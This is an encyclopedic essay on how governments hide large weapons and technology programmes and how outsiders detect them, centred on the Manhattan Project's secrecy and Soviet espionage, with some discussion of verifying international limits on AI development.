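# Concealing large dangerous technology programmes, from the Manhattan Project to AI

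## What a secret programme has to hide, and from whom

A secret programme is an organised effort to build something that a government does not want others to know about. It is much larger than most state secrets, such as a cipher, an agent's name or a fallback position in a negotiation, because it involves laboratories or factories and sometimes tens of thousands of staff. States have run such programmes to make nuclear and biological weapons, missiles and advanced computer chips. Writers on arms control now ask whether a state could also develop artificial intelligence (AI) in secret, especially after signing an agreement not to. A hidden AI project is AI development that one state conceals from others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to restrict AI development, concedes that states might struggle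 to detect a clandestine effort even with spy satellites and other intelligence.

A large programme is easier to detect than a small one because it draws more electricity, gives off more heat, buys more machinery and hires more specialists. Each of these leaves a signature, a trace that outsiders can observe. A signature can be as small as a speck of dust, or it can be an absence, as when a group of physicists who used to publish every year stops. Signatures are easier to collect now that satellite images are on sale and company records are online, but it is less clear that concealment has become harder overall, because more data also means more noise. Around 2000, Godson and Wirtz were already asking in *Strategic Denial and Deception* how globalisation and the spread of vast amounts of information would affect a state's ability to deceive.

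### Four separate secrets

A programme's existence, location, purpose and progress are separate secrets, and a government can still keep the others if one is exposed.

In an invented example, a country hides a uranium enrichment plant under a fertiliser works. The plant raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In its second year, a foreign intelligence service overhears officials arguing about a budget that matches no known ministry. The service now knows that a programme exists, but almost nothing else about it. In the fourth year, an analyst comparing satellite pictures notices that the fertiliser works has a new power line, far too heavy for making fertiliser. The service now has a possible location. The owners say they have installed an electric furnace, and nobody outside can refute them until the sixth year, when customs records show that a firm tied to the works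 has been importing parts that only an enrichment plant would need. The purpose is now hard to doubt, but outsiders can only guess how close the country is to a bomb until the eighth year, when an engineer defects and reports that two thirds of the machines do not work.

The secrets could easily come out in a different order. If a plant is beside a motorway, its location is known from the first day, but its purpose may stay secret for a decade.

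The example also shows that detection lag, the time between a programme's start and the first well-founded outside knowledge of it, depends on which secret is meant. The lag here is two years for learning that something exists, four for learning where it is and six for learning what the site is for. A figure for the lag therefore means little unless the secret is specified.

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), a law review article on American government, offers useful terms for the first of the four secrets. It calls a secret deep when outsiders have no idea that officials are hiding anything, and shallow when they know that a secret exists but not what it contains. Pozen treats these as the ends of a continuum and places a secret on it by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. Depth protects the keeper because nobody searches for what they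 do not suspect. It also varies with the audience. In the fourth year of the example, the programme is still a deep secret to the country's own newspaper readers, but a foreign intelligence service has it marked on a map.

American rules formalise this distinction. The Department of Defense runs "special access programs", which carry more protection than ordinary classified work. Officials may admit that an acknowledged programme exists, but the existence of an unacknowledged one is classified (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). *CI Glossary* (2011), a list of terms for US military counterintelligence staff, also distinguishes clandestine work, which hides the operation, from covert work, which hides the sponsor. This second distinction matters most for purchases abroad, where a front company can buy machine tools openly while hiding the state behind the purchase.

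### The observers

A foreign intelligence service has satellites, listening posts and spies, but no right to enter a programme's sites. A state's own remote collection of intelligence is called national technical means. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) strategic weapons, expressly authorise the use of these means and forbid the parties to interfere with each other's monitoring.

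Inspectors can enter sites, but mostly those the host country has declared. The best-known inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses accounting and site visits, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* says that existing tools can verify declared stockpiles at declared sites with high confidence, but that a state may have kept back undeclared weapons or be making new material elsewhere.

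Legislators approve spending, so a government usually has to tell some of them something about its secret programmes. In the United States, the Pentagon must report both acknowledged and unacknowledged programmes to Congress. The Federation of American Scientists found that only eight senior members of the defence committees may hear about a third class, the waived programmes.

Journalists and outside researchers have no spies and no right of entry. Journalists can cultivate insiders. Researchers mostly do open-source research, which means working from lawfully available material such as commercial satellite images, permits, tenders, company records and social media. Some found China's new missile silos this way. Both groups can publish what they learn, which intelligence services are often reluctant to do for fear of exposing a source.

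The programme's own staff are also a risk. Pozen argues that a secret becomes harder to keep as more insiders learn it, because more people can reveal it, deliberately or by accident, and there are more messages between them for outsiders to pick up. As a rough illustration, suppose that each employee has a one in a thousand chance per year of giving the secret away, independently of the rest. With 100 employees, the chance of a year without a leak is about 90 per cent. With 10,000, it is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or roughly one in 22,000.

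Yet programmes of that size have stayed hidden for years, so the calculation must leave something out. Employees are not independent of one another, because the same vetting, loyalties and fear of punishment act on all of them. More important, most of them do not know the secret. Compartmentalisation means giving each person only the information they need for their own task, so a pipe-fitter can leak only what he knows about the pipes. Richard Helms, a former head of the CIA quoted in the *CI Glossary*, thought this fundamental to all secret activity.

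Whether a secret holds depends on what kind of people know it, as well as how many. Pozen imagines an assassination plot known only to intelligence officers, who share the same training and a habit of silence. If a handful of government lawyers are also told, their objections may well end the plot, because their first duty is to the law.

### What each kind of evidence can show

**Images.** ODNI's *What is Intelligence?*, a guide from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, defines imagery to include the products of photography, radar and electro-optical sensors. Images are useful for establishing location. They show digging, roads, fences and power lines, and repeated passes show change. Infrared sensors can detect waste heat from a reactor, and AI data centres also have visible signatures. But images don't show intentions, and analysts mostly have to infer what is under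 a roof. Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, describes underground command posts that analysts mistook for research institutes until they had compared ten years of overhead images.

**Intercepted communications** can reveal a programme's purpose and progress if people who know about them talk where someone can listen. Even unreadable messages can be useful, because their pattern can give an operation away. *OPSEC Indicators*, American military guidance on such traces, lists new communications networks, a sudden surge in messages and a sudden silence. But an overheard official may be misinformed, boasting or repeating the official lie.

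**Human sources.** A spy, defector or whistleblower can explain what a building is for and why the work is late. The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp notes in MIT News' *Explained* that making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes many people and much time, which gives traditional intelligence some chance of detecting it, though an unreliable one in closed societies. Someone from inside one compartment can describe only that compartment, and sources sometimes invent things. Human sources might matter more than usual for a hidden AI project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that whistleblower programmes could work even if a state had split its AI development over fairly small groups of computers. The treaty proposal adds that people working on a secret project may be frightened of what they are building, which would give them a motive to report it.

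**Environmental samples.** Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the dust to a laboratory. The IAEA reports that its instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. According to IAEA guidance, analysis also shows the material's type and age, so a sample can reveal work that stopped before the inspectors arrived. Of the five kinds of evidence, this comes about as close as any to physical proof, but inspectors need physical access to the surface to collect it.

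The method is much weaker from a distance. Plants that extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel release the gas krypton-85, but the atmosphere already holds so much of it that a small plant's output soon becomes hard to distinguish from the background. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, judges that finding such a plant at an unknown site would take a dense network of fixed stations. It rates large-scale air sampling at random locations as more promising, since this might detect significant production within the time needed to separate enough plutonium for a first bomb. Kemp's survey of the field, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), found that no country had yet deployed a robust system and concluded that long-term verification would need other methods. Kemp told MIT News that once a state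 has the material, it could assemble the weapon in an office building or a big kitchen. Particle sampling cannot detect the training of an AI model, which leaves no telltale particles.

*OPSEC Indicators* lists budgets, technical journals, company advertisements and notices to sailors and pilots about test areas as things that can give away military research. It also lists unusually visible security, since passers-by can infer from a guarded fence which project is important. Spending leaves records too, and because AI development is so expensive, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring purchases of chips and data centre components.

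Records often don't include an address. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would locate more, although small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

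A government can work against all five kinds of evidence through denial, which hides true signs from an observer, and deception, which supplies false signs or, as Bruce adds, true ones selected to mislead. Deception usually relies on a cover story, a false but plausible account of what a site, purchase or organisation is for. The electric furnace in the fertiliser works was an example. Successful deception is worse for observers than denial because it leaves them confident in a false conclusion, while denial tends to leave them aware that they don't know.

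### Suspicion, proof and two ways of being wrong

One trace is seldom conclusive. The heavy power line, for example, could have fed a furnace. Analysts therefore look for traces that belong together or that break a pattern. *OPSEC Indicators* gives the example of equipment for servicing strategic bombers seen at a fighter base. An analyst will suspect that bombers are coming and look for other signs of them. Intelligence officers call it cueing when one source points another at a target. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that exposure now comes from correlating ordinary behaviour across physical and digital systems, and requires no single dramatic discovery.

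Kemp describes how such a chain might work for uranium. A cheap sensor picks up a particle that only uranium processing produces, weather data narrow its origin to a few buildings or city blocks, and inspectors, who so far have only a suspicion, ask to go inside. If the state refuses, Kemp expects other governments to presume the worst, but they would still lack proof.

The amount of proof needed depends on what it will be used for. Requesting a visit requires a decent lead. Sanctions require a case that other governments will accept, which may be hard to make if the best evidence comes from a spy who can't be named. Before bombing a building, a government needs to be right about both its location and its purpose.

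Observers can miss a programme that exists or raise a false alarm about one that does not. With the same evidence, reducing the chance of one error increases the chance of the other. Because hidden programmes are rare, even an accurate method of detection can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that one building among 1,000 conceals a plant, and that a method flags that building 95 per cent of the time and each of the others 2 per cent of the time. It will probably flag the building with the plant, along with about 20 others, so the chance that any given flagged building contains the plant is less than one in twenty.

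If a searcher adds a second method, equally good and fully independent, and acts only when both agree, a building that both flag is the plant about 70 per cent of the time. But the chance of missing the plant roughly doubles, from 5 to 10 per cent. The gain also depends on independence, which a good deception destroys by feeding the same false story into several channels at once. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as a facility shrinks, it becomes harder to tell from an ordinary building and the number of candidate buildings grows, both of which make the search less reliable.

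An intelligence service can also be too alert to deception. Bruce recounts that in the two decades up to 1974, the CIA's counterintelligence staff exaggerated Soviet deception and saw it everywhere. The resulting excesses made many officers hostile to later warnings about deception, including sound ones.

### What to ask of each case

We can compare a wartime bomb project with a chip factory or a data centre by asking the same questions about each. How many people worked on it, and how much plant did it need? Which of the four secrets did the government try to keep, and from which observers? It may have cared more about hiding the programme from its own legislature than from a foreign rival, or have stopped trying to hide the site and concealed only the purpose. Did an image, an intercept, a person, a particle or a document reveal the programme, or did several, with one leading to the next?

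It is hard to measure how long each programme took to detect, because start dates are often arguable, and so is the moment at which a rumour became well-founded knowledge. The known cases are also a biased sample, since they exclude any programme that nobody has discovered. Average lags calculated from them therefore probably make detection look quicker than it is.

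## How the Manhattan Project was kept secret at home

The Manhattan Project was the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The army took charge of it in 1942 and soon appointed General Leslie Groves to lead it. In February 1945 Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, reported in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the project had 120,000 employees and had already spent $1.2 billion. The government was hiding the project from Germany, Japan and its ally the Soviet Union. It also had to hide it from Americans, because anything printed in a local newspaper or said in a Santa Fe bar could reach a foreign agent.

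### The physicists' attempt at silence

Some physicists tried to keep nuclear fission secret before the government took any interest in it. In late 1938 researchers discovered that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released two or more new neutrons, these could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject until they knew how dangerous it was. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard suggested this to him. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs Szilard's campaign from private papers and interviews.

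In early February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, to warn him that a cable proposing secrecy might follow. No cable came for weeks. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia had just found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Fermi found secrecy repugnant, but he accepted a majority decision and asked the journal to hold the papers back.

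At the end of March Szilard's circle finally cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but would not print the papers. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists, another American group and the editor of the *Physical Review* promised their support.

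Joliot refused, partly because he disliked secrecy in principle. He and his colleagues also thought a bomb was many years away, but they hoped to develop nuclear power and needed to publish first to raise money for it. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, or that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands. They had probably also seen a mistaken news agency report that Americans had already announced the same result. Weart adds that only two refugees were behind the plan as far as the French knew, and that the French might have found it more plausible coming from Fermi or Niels Bohr.

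One refusal was enough to end the attempt at secrecy, because any group that stayed silent would now lose credit for its discoveries to the Paris group. The Columbia papers went to press. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and scientists in Britain and Germany responded by alerting their governments.

Self-censorship worked a year later. By then the war had stopped British, French and German laboratories from publishing, so an American who held back a result no longer risked seeing it in a European journal. The new plan also required less of each physicist. In June 1940, with France collapsing, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors through a committee of the National Research Council. They agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee passed the sensitive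 ones to a few researchers and expected them to be published eventually with their original dates. Breit needed only the editors to agree, rather than every laboratory, and the government played no part.

The papers withheld from publication contained important results, including Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. German physicists measured the same property incorrectly and turned to the rare isotope deuterium, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy was noticeable, though, because American journals that had been full of papers on fission now carried almost nothing about it.

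### Dividing the work

Government research was already compartmentalised when the army took over, and the army extended the practice to almost everything. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history by the National Counterintelligence Center, sets out the rules. Managers were to limit what each employee could know and organise staff into small teams that did not inspect or discuss each other's work.

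Groves's staff applied the same principle to industry. They broke up the blueprints for the production plants so that nobody could work out the whole design from one set. They ordered equipment on condition that no item was made and assembled in the same place. Once the plants were ready to run, managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers, which made the purchases harder to detect than a single large order would have been. The project also gave codenames to places, materials and people. Plutonium was called "94", and the physicist Arthur Compton travelled as A. H. Comas.

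At Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, the colour of a badge showed what its wearer could know. Bernstein's *Secrets*, a review of a history of nuclear secrecy, describes the system. Guards had yellow badges and could hear nothing classified. Technicians and secretaries had red badges and could know a great deal about their own jobs but nothing beyond them. White badges gave access to the laboratory's secrets on a need-to-know basis. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, stretched the need-to-know rule by holding a weekly colloquium for everyone with a white badge, so that scientists from different divisions could hear about each other's problems.

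Oppenheimer had less freedom with other sites. In June 1943 he, Groves and Compton agreed on what information Los Alamos could exchange with Compton's laboratory in Chicago. They named the people who could take part and excluded weapons, production reactors and timetables. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a group leader he sent had to travel to Chicago in person. Within weeks Oppenheimer and Edward Teller worried that these channels were inadequate.

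Other scientists objected more loudly. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy meant working "with three hands tied behind your back". Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because people who each held part of the answer never met. Groves believed the opposite, because the rule made people "stick to their knitting". Neither man could test his claim, and both had an interest in the answer. James Franck, another physicist who had disliked the policy, probably took the fairest view of the three. He conceded in September 1945 that the army had been right to be strict, but said that the "stiff price" had been wasted talent and lost time.

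Groves broke his own security rules when they threatened the schedule. In 1943 a counterintelligence officer concluded that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party and suggested, as one option, replacing him. Groves ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer immediately because he considered him essential to the project.

### Fences, letters and telephones

Distance protected Los Alamos best. It stood on army land, far from other towns, and security officers tried to keep any mention of it out of the press. Distance did much less for the two production sites, the Clinton works at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Both were too big to go unnoticed. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the government moved about 1,200 people off the land at Hanford. Some of the seizures went to court. In the spring of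 1943 the contractor, Du Pont, was looking for housing for thousands of workers, and local resentment produced rumours and hostile newspaper articles. The army had given up on hiding Hanford's location and was trying to keep only its purpose secret. It sent Colonel Franklin Matthias and his staff to talk to service clubs, in the hope of calming people before they became too curious.

Censors at Los Alamos read letters regularly from late 1943, and the physicist Richard Feynman amused himself by annoying them in his letters to his wife. Telephones across the project carried stickers reminding employees to be careful. When agents suspected someone of spying, they set up listening posts and hid recording devices. Some agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians or gamblers. Bodyguards accompanied Oppenheimer and Fermi almost everywhere, sometimes passing as drivers. Wellerstein (2013), in *Narratives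 of Manhattan Project secrecy*, points out that people at the secret sites had no real division between work and life. At Oak Ridge, even recreational sport was part of the security system.

### Money from a Congress that did not know

The army could spend only money that Congress had approved. At first it paid for the project from general funds for the Corps of Engineers and a budget line called "Expediting Production", neither of which mentioned a bomb. In closed sessions, officials told a House subcommittee only that the requests were so large because of an important secret project.

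Keeping the project secret became harder when it needed at least $600 million for a single year. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, told three leaders of the House of Representatives what the weapon was and what it would cost. In June Stimson and Bush told four senators. The seven legislators promised to get the money approved without public discussion, and most other members accepted their word that the work was secret and necessary.

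The members of Congress who resisted mostly suspected waste rather than a bomb. Constituents had told them about expensive housing and huge construction sites. When a Senate committee on war spending, chaired by Harry Truman, decided to visit Hanford, the War Department refused. Truman learned what the project was only after he became president in April 1945. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, let officials talk him out of one visit, but in February 1945 he threatened to demand an investigation.

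Patterson described the resulting meeting to Stimson. He had told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know what the project was, but that it was the department's most secret and important. He had also reproached Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the money was for. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Stimson and one of Engel's fellow congressmen persuaded him not to object on the floor of the House, in return for a visit. In May Engel and four other members of the Appropriations Committee spent two days touring Oak Ridge.

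Keeping the project secret from Congress depended on the leaders of both parties, who knew about it and so could vouch for it, and on the patience of the other members. Patterson reported "growing restlessness and impatience", and it is doubtful whether the arrangement would have lasted another year or two.

### Asking editors not to mention the atom

The government had no legal power to stop newspapers from writing about atomic energy. During the war an Office of Censorship issued a code of subjects that editors and broadcasters agreed to avoid, but compliance was entirely voluntary, according to Physics Today. The office could do little more than rebuke editors or ask them to withdraw a story.

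Bush proposed in February 1943 that the code should cover atomic energy. Groves and the head of army intelligence hesitated, fearing that a request might do more harm than good. An official at the Office of Censorship, a former newspaper editor, convinced them that nothing else would keep the subject out of the press. On 28 June 1943 the Office's director, Byron Price, sent a note to all editors and broadcasters. The code already covered new or secret weapons, and Price asked them to include under that heading atomic energy, atom smashing and fission; military uses of radioactive materials, heavy water and cyclotrons; and a list of elements including uranium, thorium, hafnium and ytterbium.

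Groves's worry was reasonable, because newspapers had run sensational stories about atomic power in 1939 and an editor who remembered them could now guess why the subject was off limits. In Pozen's terms, the note turned a deep secret into a shallow one for the whole American press. The length of the list may have helped a little, since hafnium and ytterbium had no obvious use in a bomb and a reader could not tell which items mattered. But the secret was protected mainly because editors kept the note to themselves, and because anyone who printed the forbidden words would do more damage than the note had.

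The Office of Censorship warned that total silence in the local papers would also attract attention near Hanford and Oak Ridge, where everyone could see the construction. Groves therefore allowed local stories on subjects such as land seizures, provided they did not reveal the project's purpose or connect one site with another. Matthias promised the papers around Hanford news they could use, and early word when the project was made public. He says he kept the promise on the day of Hiroshima. Project staff monitored some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips.

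In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist wrote that Senator Truman's committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar army project in Washington State. At about the same time, newspapers in Tennessee quoted the head of the state's draft service as saying that the Clinton works was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship got both stories withdrawn before they spread far.

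Groves considered a radio broadcast about atomic explosions potentially the most damaging leak. In a memoir passage quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, he traces it to a scientist outside the project who had apparently picked up hints from project scientists in the same city. A friend of the scientist wrote the script, and a network newsreader delivered it from a small affiliated station, where apparently nobody checked it against the censorship code.

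Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, ranks "Forbidden City", a *Cleveland Press* article of 13 March 1944, as the worst because of the clues it gave a spy. Its author, John Raper, had been on holiday in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos and put its population at 5,000 to 6,000. He had heard that work was so strictly divided that no mechanic could finish a piece before passing it on, and that people nearby had heard tremendous explosions. He also identified Oppenheimer as the man in charge, a name that pointed an informed reader towards theoretical physics. The article never mentioned an atomic bomb, but it described the armed guards and repeated rumours about poison gas and a ray that stopped aircraft engines. Despite the sillier rumours, Wellerstein judges that it sounded authentic enough to suggest that something serious was going on.

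The security officer at Los Alamos thought nobody could have prevented Raper's article. Thousands of local construction workers had been to the site, staff went shopping in Santa Fe, and Raper could have found the rest in *Who's Who*. Groves looked into having him drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

### An exploding ammunition store

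Inside the project, security officers used cover stories as well as silence. They gave workers at one of the uranium plants a plausible but false account of the process and its product, which left those who believed it with less reason to look for the truth. The officers also warned workers to use even this account only on the job.

The first bomb test, codenamed Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945 and needed a cover story because the flash could not be hidden. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Trinity* cites witnesses 150 miles away, and a navy pilot near Albuquerque who asked air traffic control what had happened and was told only, "Don't fly south." The journalist William Laurence had drafted press releases two months earlier, according to Restricted Data's *Trinity test press releases (May 1945)*. In the version issued to the public, reproduced in Trinity Remembered's *Official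 Statement*, the commander of the nearby Alamogordo air base reported that a remote ammunition magazine had exploded without hurting anyone. The commander added that the army might have to move a few civilians from their homes temporarily because of gas shells in the magazine. That would have explained an evacuation if radioactive fallout had made one necessary.

Groves held the statement back until reports from around the state were reaching the Associated Press in Albuquerque. In a memorandum to Stimson two days later, excerpted in Air Force Magazine's *The Blind Saw the Light* (2015), he reported that the Office of Censorship had then limited coverage to the official release and, in local papers, short accounts from eyewitnesses, including a blind woman who had seen the light. A determined reporter with a car could have disproved the official story, but it only had to last the three weeks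 until Hiroshima.

### Was it the best-kept secret of the war?

The director of the Office of Censorship called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war", the *New York Times* reported on 9 August 1945 (History News Network, *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*). The army promoted the same idea, and published so many stories about its clever precautions that Groves got into trouble for revealing methods.

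From September 1943, security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, and took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. Aftergood (2014), in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, found these figures in a newly declassified volume of the army's official history. If the count runs to the end of the war, they opened about two investigations a day. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, and some came from people with no link to the project. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, comparing it unfavourably with the power of God. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

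High case numbers partly reflect diligence, since an office that follows up every rumour will open many files. Aftergood notes that offenders usually got a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act, and that the official history attributes the secrecy achieved more to patriotism than to fear of punishment.

Wellerstein rejects the "best-kept secret" story as publicity. The American and foreign press had printed leaks about the project and about atomic energy in general. Just before Hiroshima, it was an open secret among politicians and journalists in Washington that the army was working on an atomic weapon. Aftergood (2014) points out in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that Soviet agents had obtained a great deal from inside the project, although the officials who wrote its history still believed otherwise. In a radio interview with WQXR, Wellerstein estimated that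 a major newspaper broke the atomic censorship in some way every couple of weeks. The president of the University of California, which managed Los Alamos, did not know what the laboratory was really for and announced in a speech that the university had a big secret laboratory working on a death ray.

This seems right, but it applies unevenly to the four secrets. The project's existence was a shallow secret in Washington, and its locations were common knowledge nearby. A small circle knew its purpose, and a larger one guessed it. Its progress stayed much more secret, and hardly anyone outside knew how close the army was to a working bomb or when it would use one. Wilson (2021), reviewing Wellerstein's later book in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, takes it to show that nuclear secrecy was powerful but "messy, inconsistent, and often self-defeating".

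### A formula for leaks

Could anyone have predicted whether such a large workforce would keep quiet? Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a model, which he built to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would soon come out. It assumes that any insider can expose the whole secret, and that each does so independently of the others with a small probability p per year. With N insiders, the chance L that the secret has failed after t years is

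L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three real scandals. The lowest value comes from PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders, assumed that exposure took six years, and assumed that the chance of failure had reached at least one half by then. This gives a p of about 4 in a million.

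Estimates of the Manhattan Project's workforce range from Patterson's 120,000 to about 130,000, so this calculation uses N = 125,000, with t = 3 years for the period from the army's takeover to Hiroshima. The chance that nobody exposes the secret in a given year, (1 − p)^N, is then about 0.61. That gives a failure rate of 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 a year, or 1.18 over three years, and a probability of exposure of 1 − exp(−1.18), or roughly 0.69. On these figures the project had about a 31 per cent chance of reaching August 1945 unexposed, so keeping the secret that long would have been lucky but not astonishing.

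That calculation treats the workforce as constant. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixes an error in the original paper's formula for groups that change in size. Instead of multiplying the rate by time, it uses an integral, which adds up the rate as it varies and gives the same result for a constant workforce. But the project started small, and if its workforce had grown at a constant rate to 125,000 over the three years, the corrected formula would give a risk of about 0.47.

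The corrected formula still uses the probability of at least one leak in a year as if it were a rate, so the rate can never exceed one leak a year, however many people know the secret. Multiplying the independent chances together gives 0.78 for the constant workforce, not 0.69.

The choice of N matters far more than either refinement. Grimes accepts that only people with adequate knowledge of a secret should count, and most of Groves's employees did not know what they were making. If 1,000 of them knew (an invented figure), the risk over three years falls to about 1 per cent. With the same 1,000 people and Grimes's highest estimate of p, which comes from a scandal over FBI forensic work, the risk is 48 per cent. This range is too wide for the model to be of much use in this case.

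The insiders' chances of leaking were also not independent. They all worked under a security staff that responded to each leak with interviews and warnings, which presumably made the next one less likely. Shared circumstances could also make leaks more likely, as when thousands of builders took similar gossip from Los Alamos into the same few towns. And people did not need to know what Oppenheimer was building to help give it away. Raper learned a good deal from residents of Santa Fe.

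The weakest assumption in Grimes's model is that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Over two years, 1,500 leak cases among 125,000 people would be about 6 per 1,000 people per year, more than a thousand times Grimes's p, yet the project did not become public. A leak exposes a project only if someone notices it, picks it out from the false reports, connects it with other fragments, and is willing and able to act on it. Newspapers of the time were full of stories about imaginary weapons such as freeze bombs, and Wellerstein thinks Axis intelligence in America was too poor to sort the true rumours from the rest. Officials could also keep a correct guess from spreading. After Raper's article appeared, *Time* magazine planned a follow-up about atom smashing on the West Coast, but the Office of Censorship persuaded it not to run the story.

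## What foreign intelligence learned of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project's secrecy held against Germany and Japan, which barely looked for the project, but failed against the Soviet Union, an ally with informants inside it. Soviet intelligence heard of British and American plans for a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up an organisation to build one. Germany and Japan picked up rumours, but neither had well-founded knowledge of the project when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. All three countries faced the same physical security and censorship, so the differences in what they learned were mostly due to their own efforts and access to informants.

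### From London to Moscow

The first detailed information came from Britain. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, six physicists advising the British government, reported that a bomb was feasible and would need only about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The report reached Moscow in October, according to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister with access to the committee's work. Cairncross denied being the source in 1993, according to the US Department of Energy history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI).

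The Soviet government did nothing with the report at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and a weapon that was years away could not stop it. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet police and intelligence services, also suspected a trap, because the material from his British agents seemed too good to be true.

Without seeing any stolen documents, the young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on fission. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. When he later looked for responses in foreign journals, he found that nobody had cited the discovery and that papers on fission had stopped appearing. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Gregory Breit's committee was largely responsible for the silence in the journals. According to Wellerstein, a group of Indian physicists reached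 the same conclusion.

Flerov could infer that a programme existed and guess its purpose, but he could not learn from the journals where it was or how far it had got. His letter may have mattered less than its fame suggests. Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations with Otto Frisch had led to the MAUD committee, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that it was unclear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself. Stalin also had intelligence about German work on a bomb.

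In September 1942 Stalin ordered a small research project. That autumn officials showed the MAUD report to Igor Kurchatov, who became the project's scientific director. He judged that very good physicists had written the report and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

### Insiders at Los Alamos

Soviet recruiters did badly in the United States at first. The historian John Earl Haynes says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017) that Moscow sent its New York station a list of leading scientists to approach, and that the station failed to recruit any of them. American counterintelligence blocked several other attempts. Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, offered his notes to a Communist Party organiser whose house the FBI had bugged. When FBI agents saw the chemist Clarence Hiskey meeting an officer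 of Soviet military intelligence, the army called him up and posted him to rural Canada. The army did not need the evidence a trial would require, because moving a suspect was enough to stop the loss of secrets.

These methods depended on the suspect meeting someone the FBI was already watching. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security officers caught no spies at Los Alamos, despite the opened letters and monitored telephones.

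The most valuable Soviet source was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and secret communist who had offered to spy for the Soviet Union while in Britain in late 1941. He came to America with a British delegation and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. His handlers lost contact with him for months because they did not know where he had gone and he had nobody to report to in New Mexico. When they found him, he told them that plutonium nuclei split spontaneously at a high rate, which Soviet physicists could not have measured because they had no plutonium. Because of this high rate, a plutonium bomb needed implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes the core. In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the bomb.

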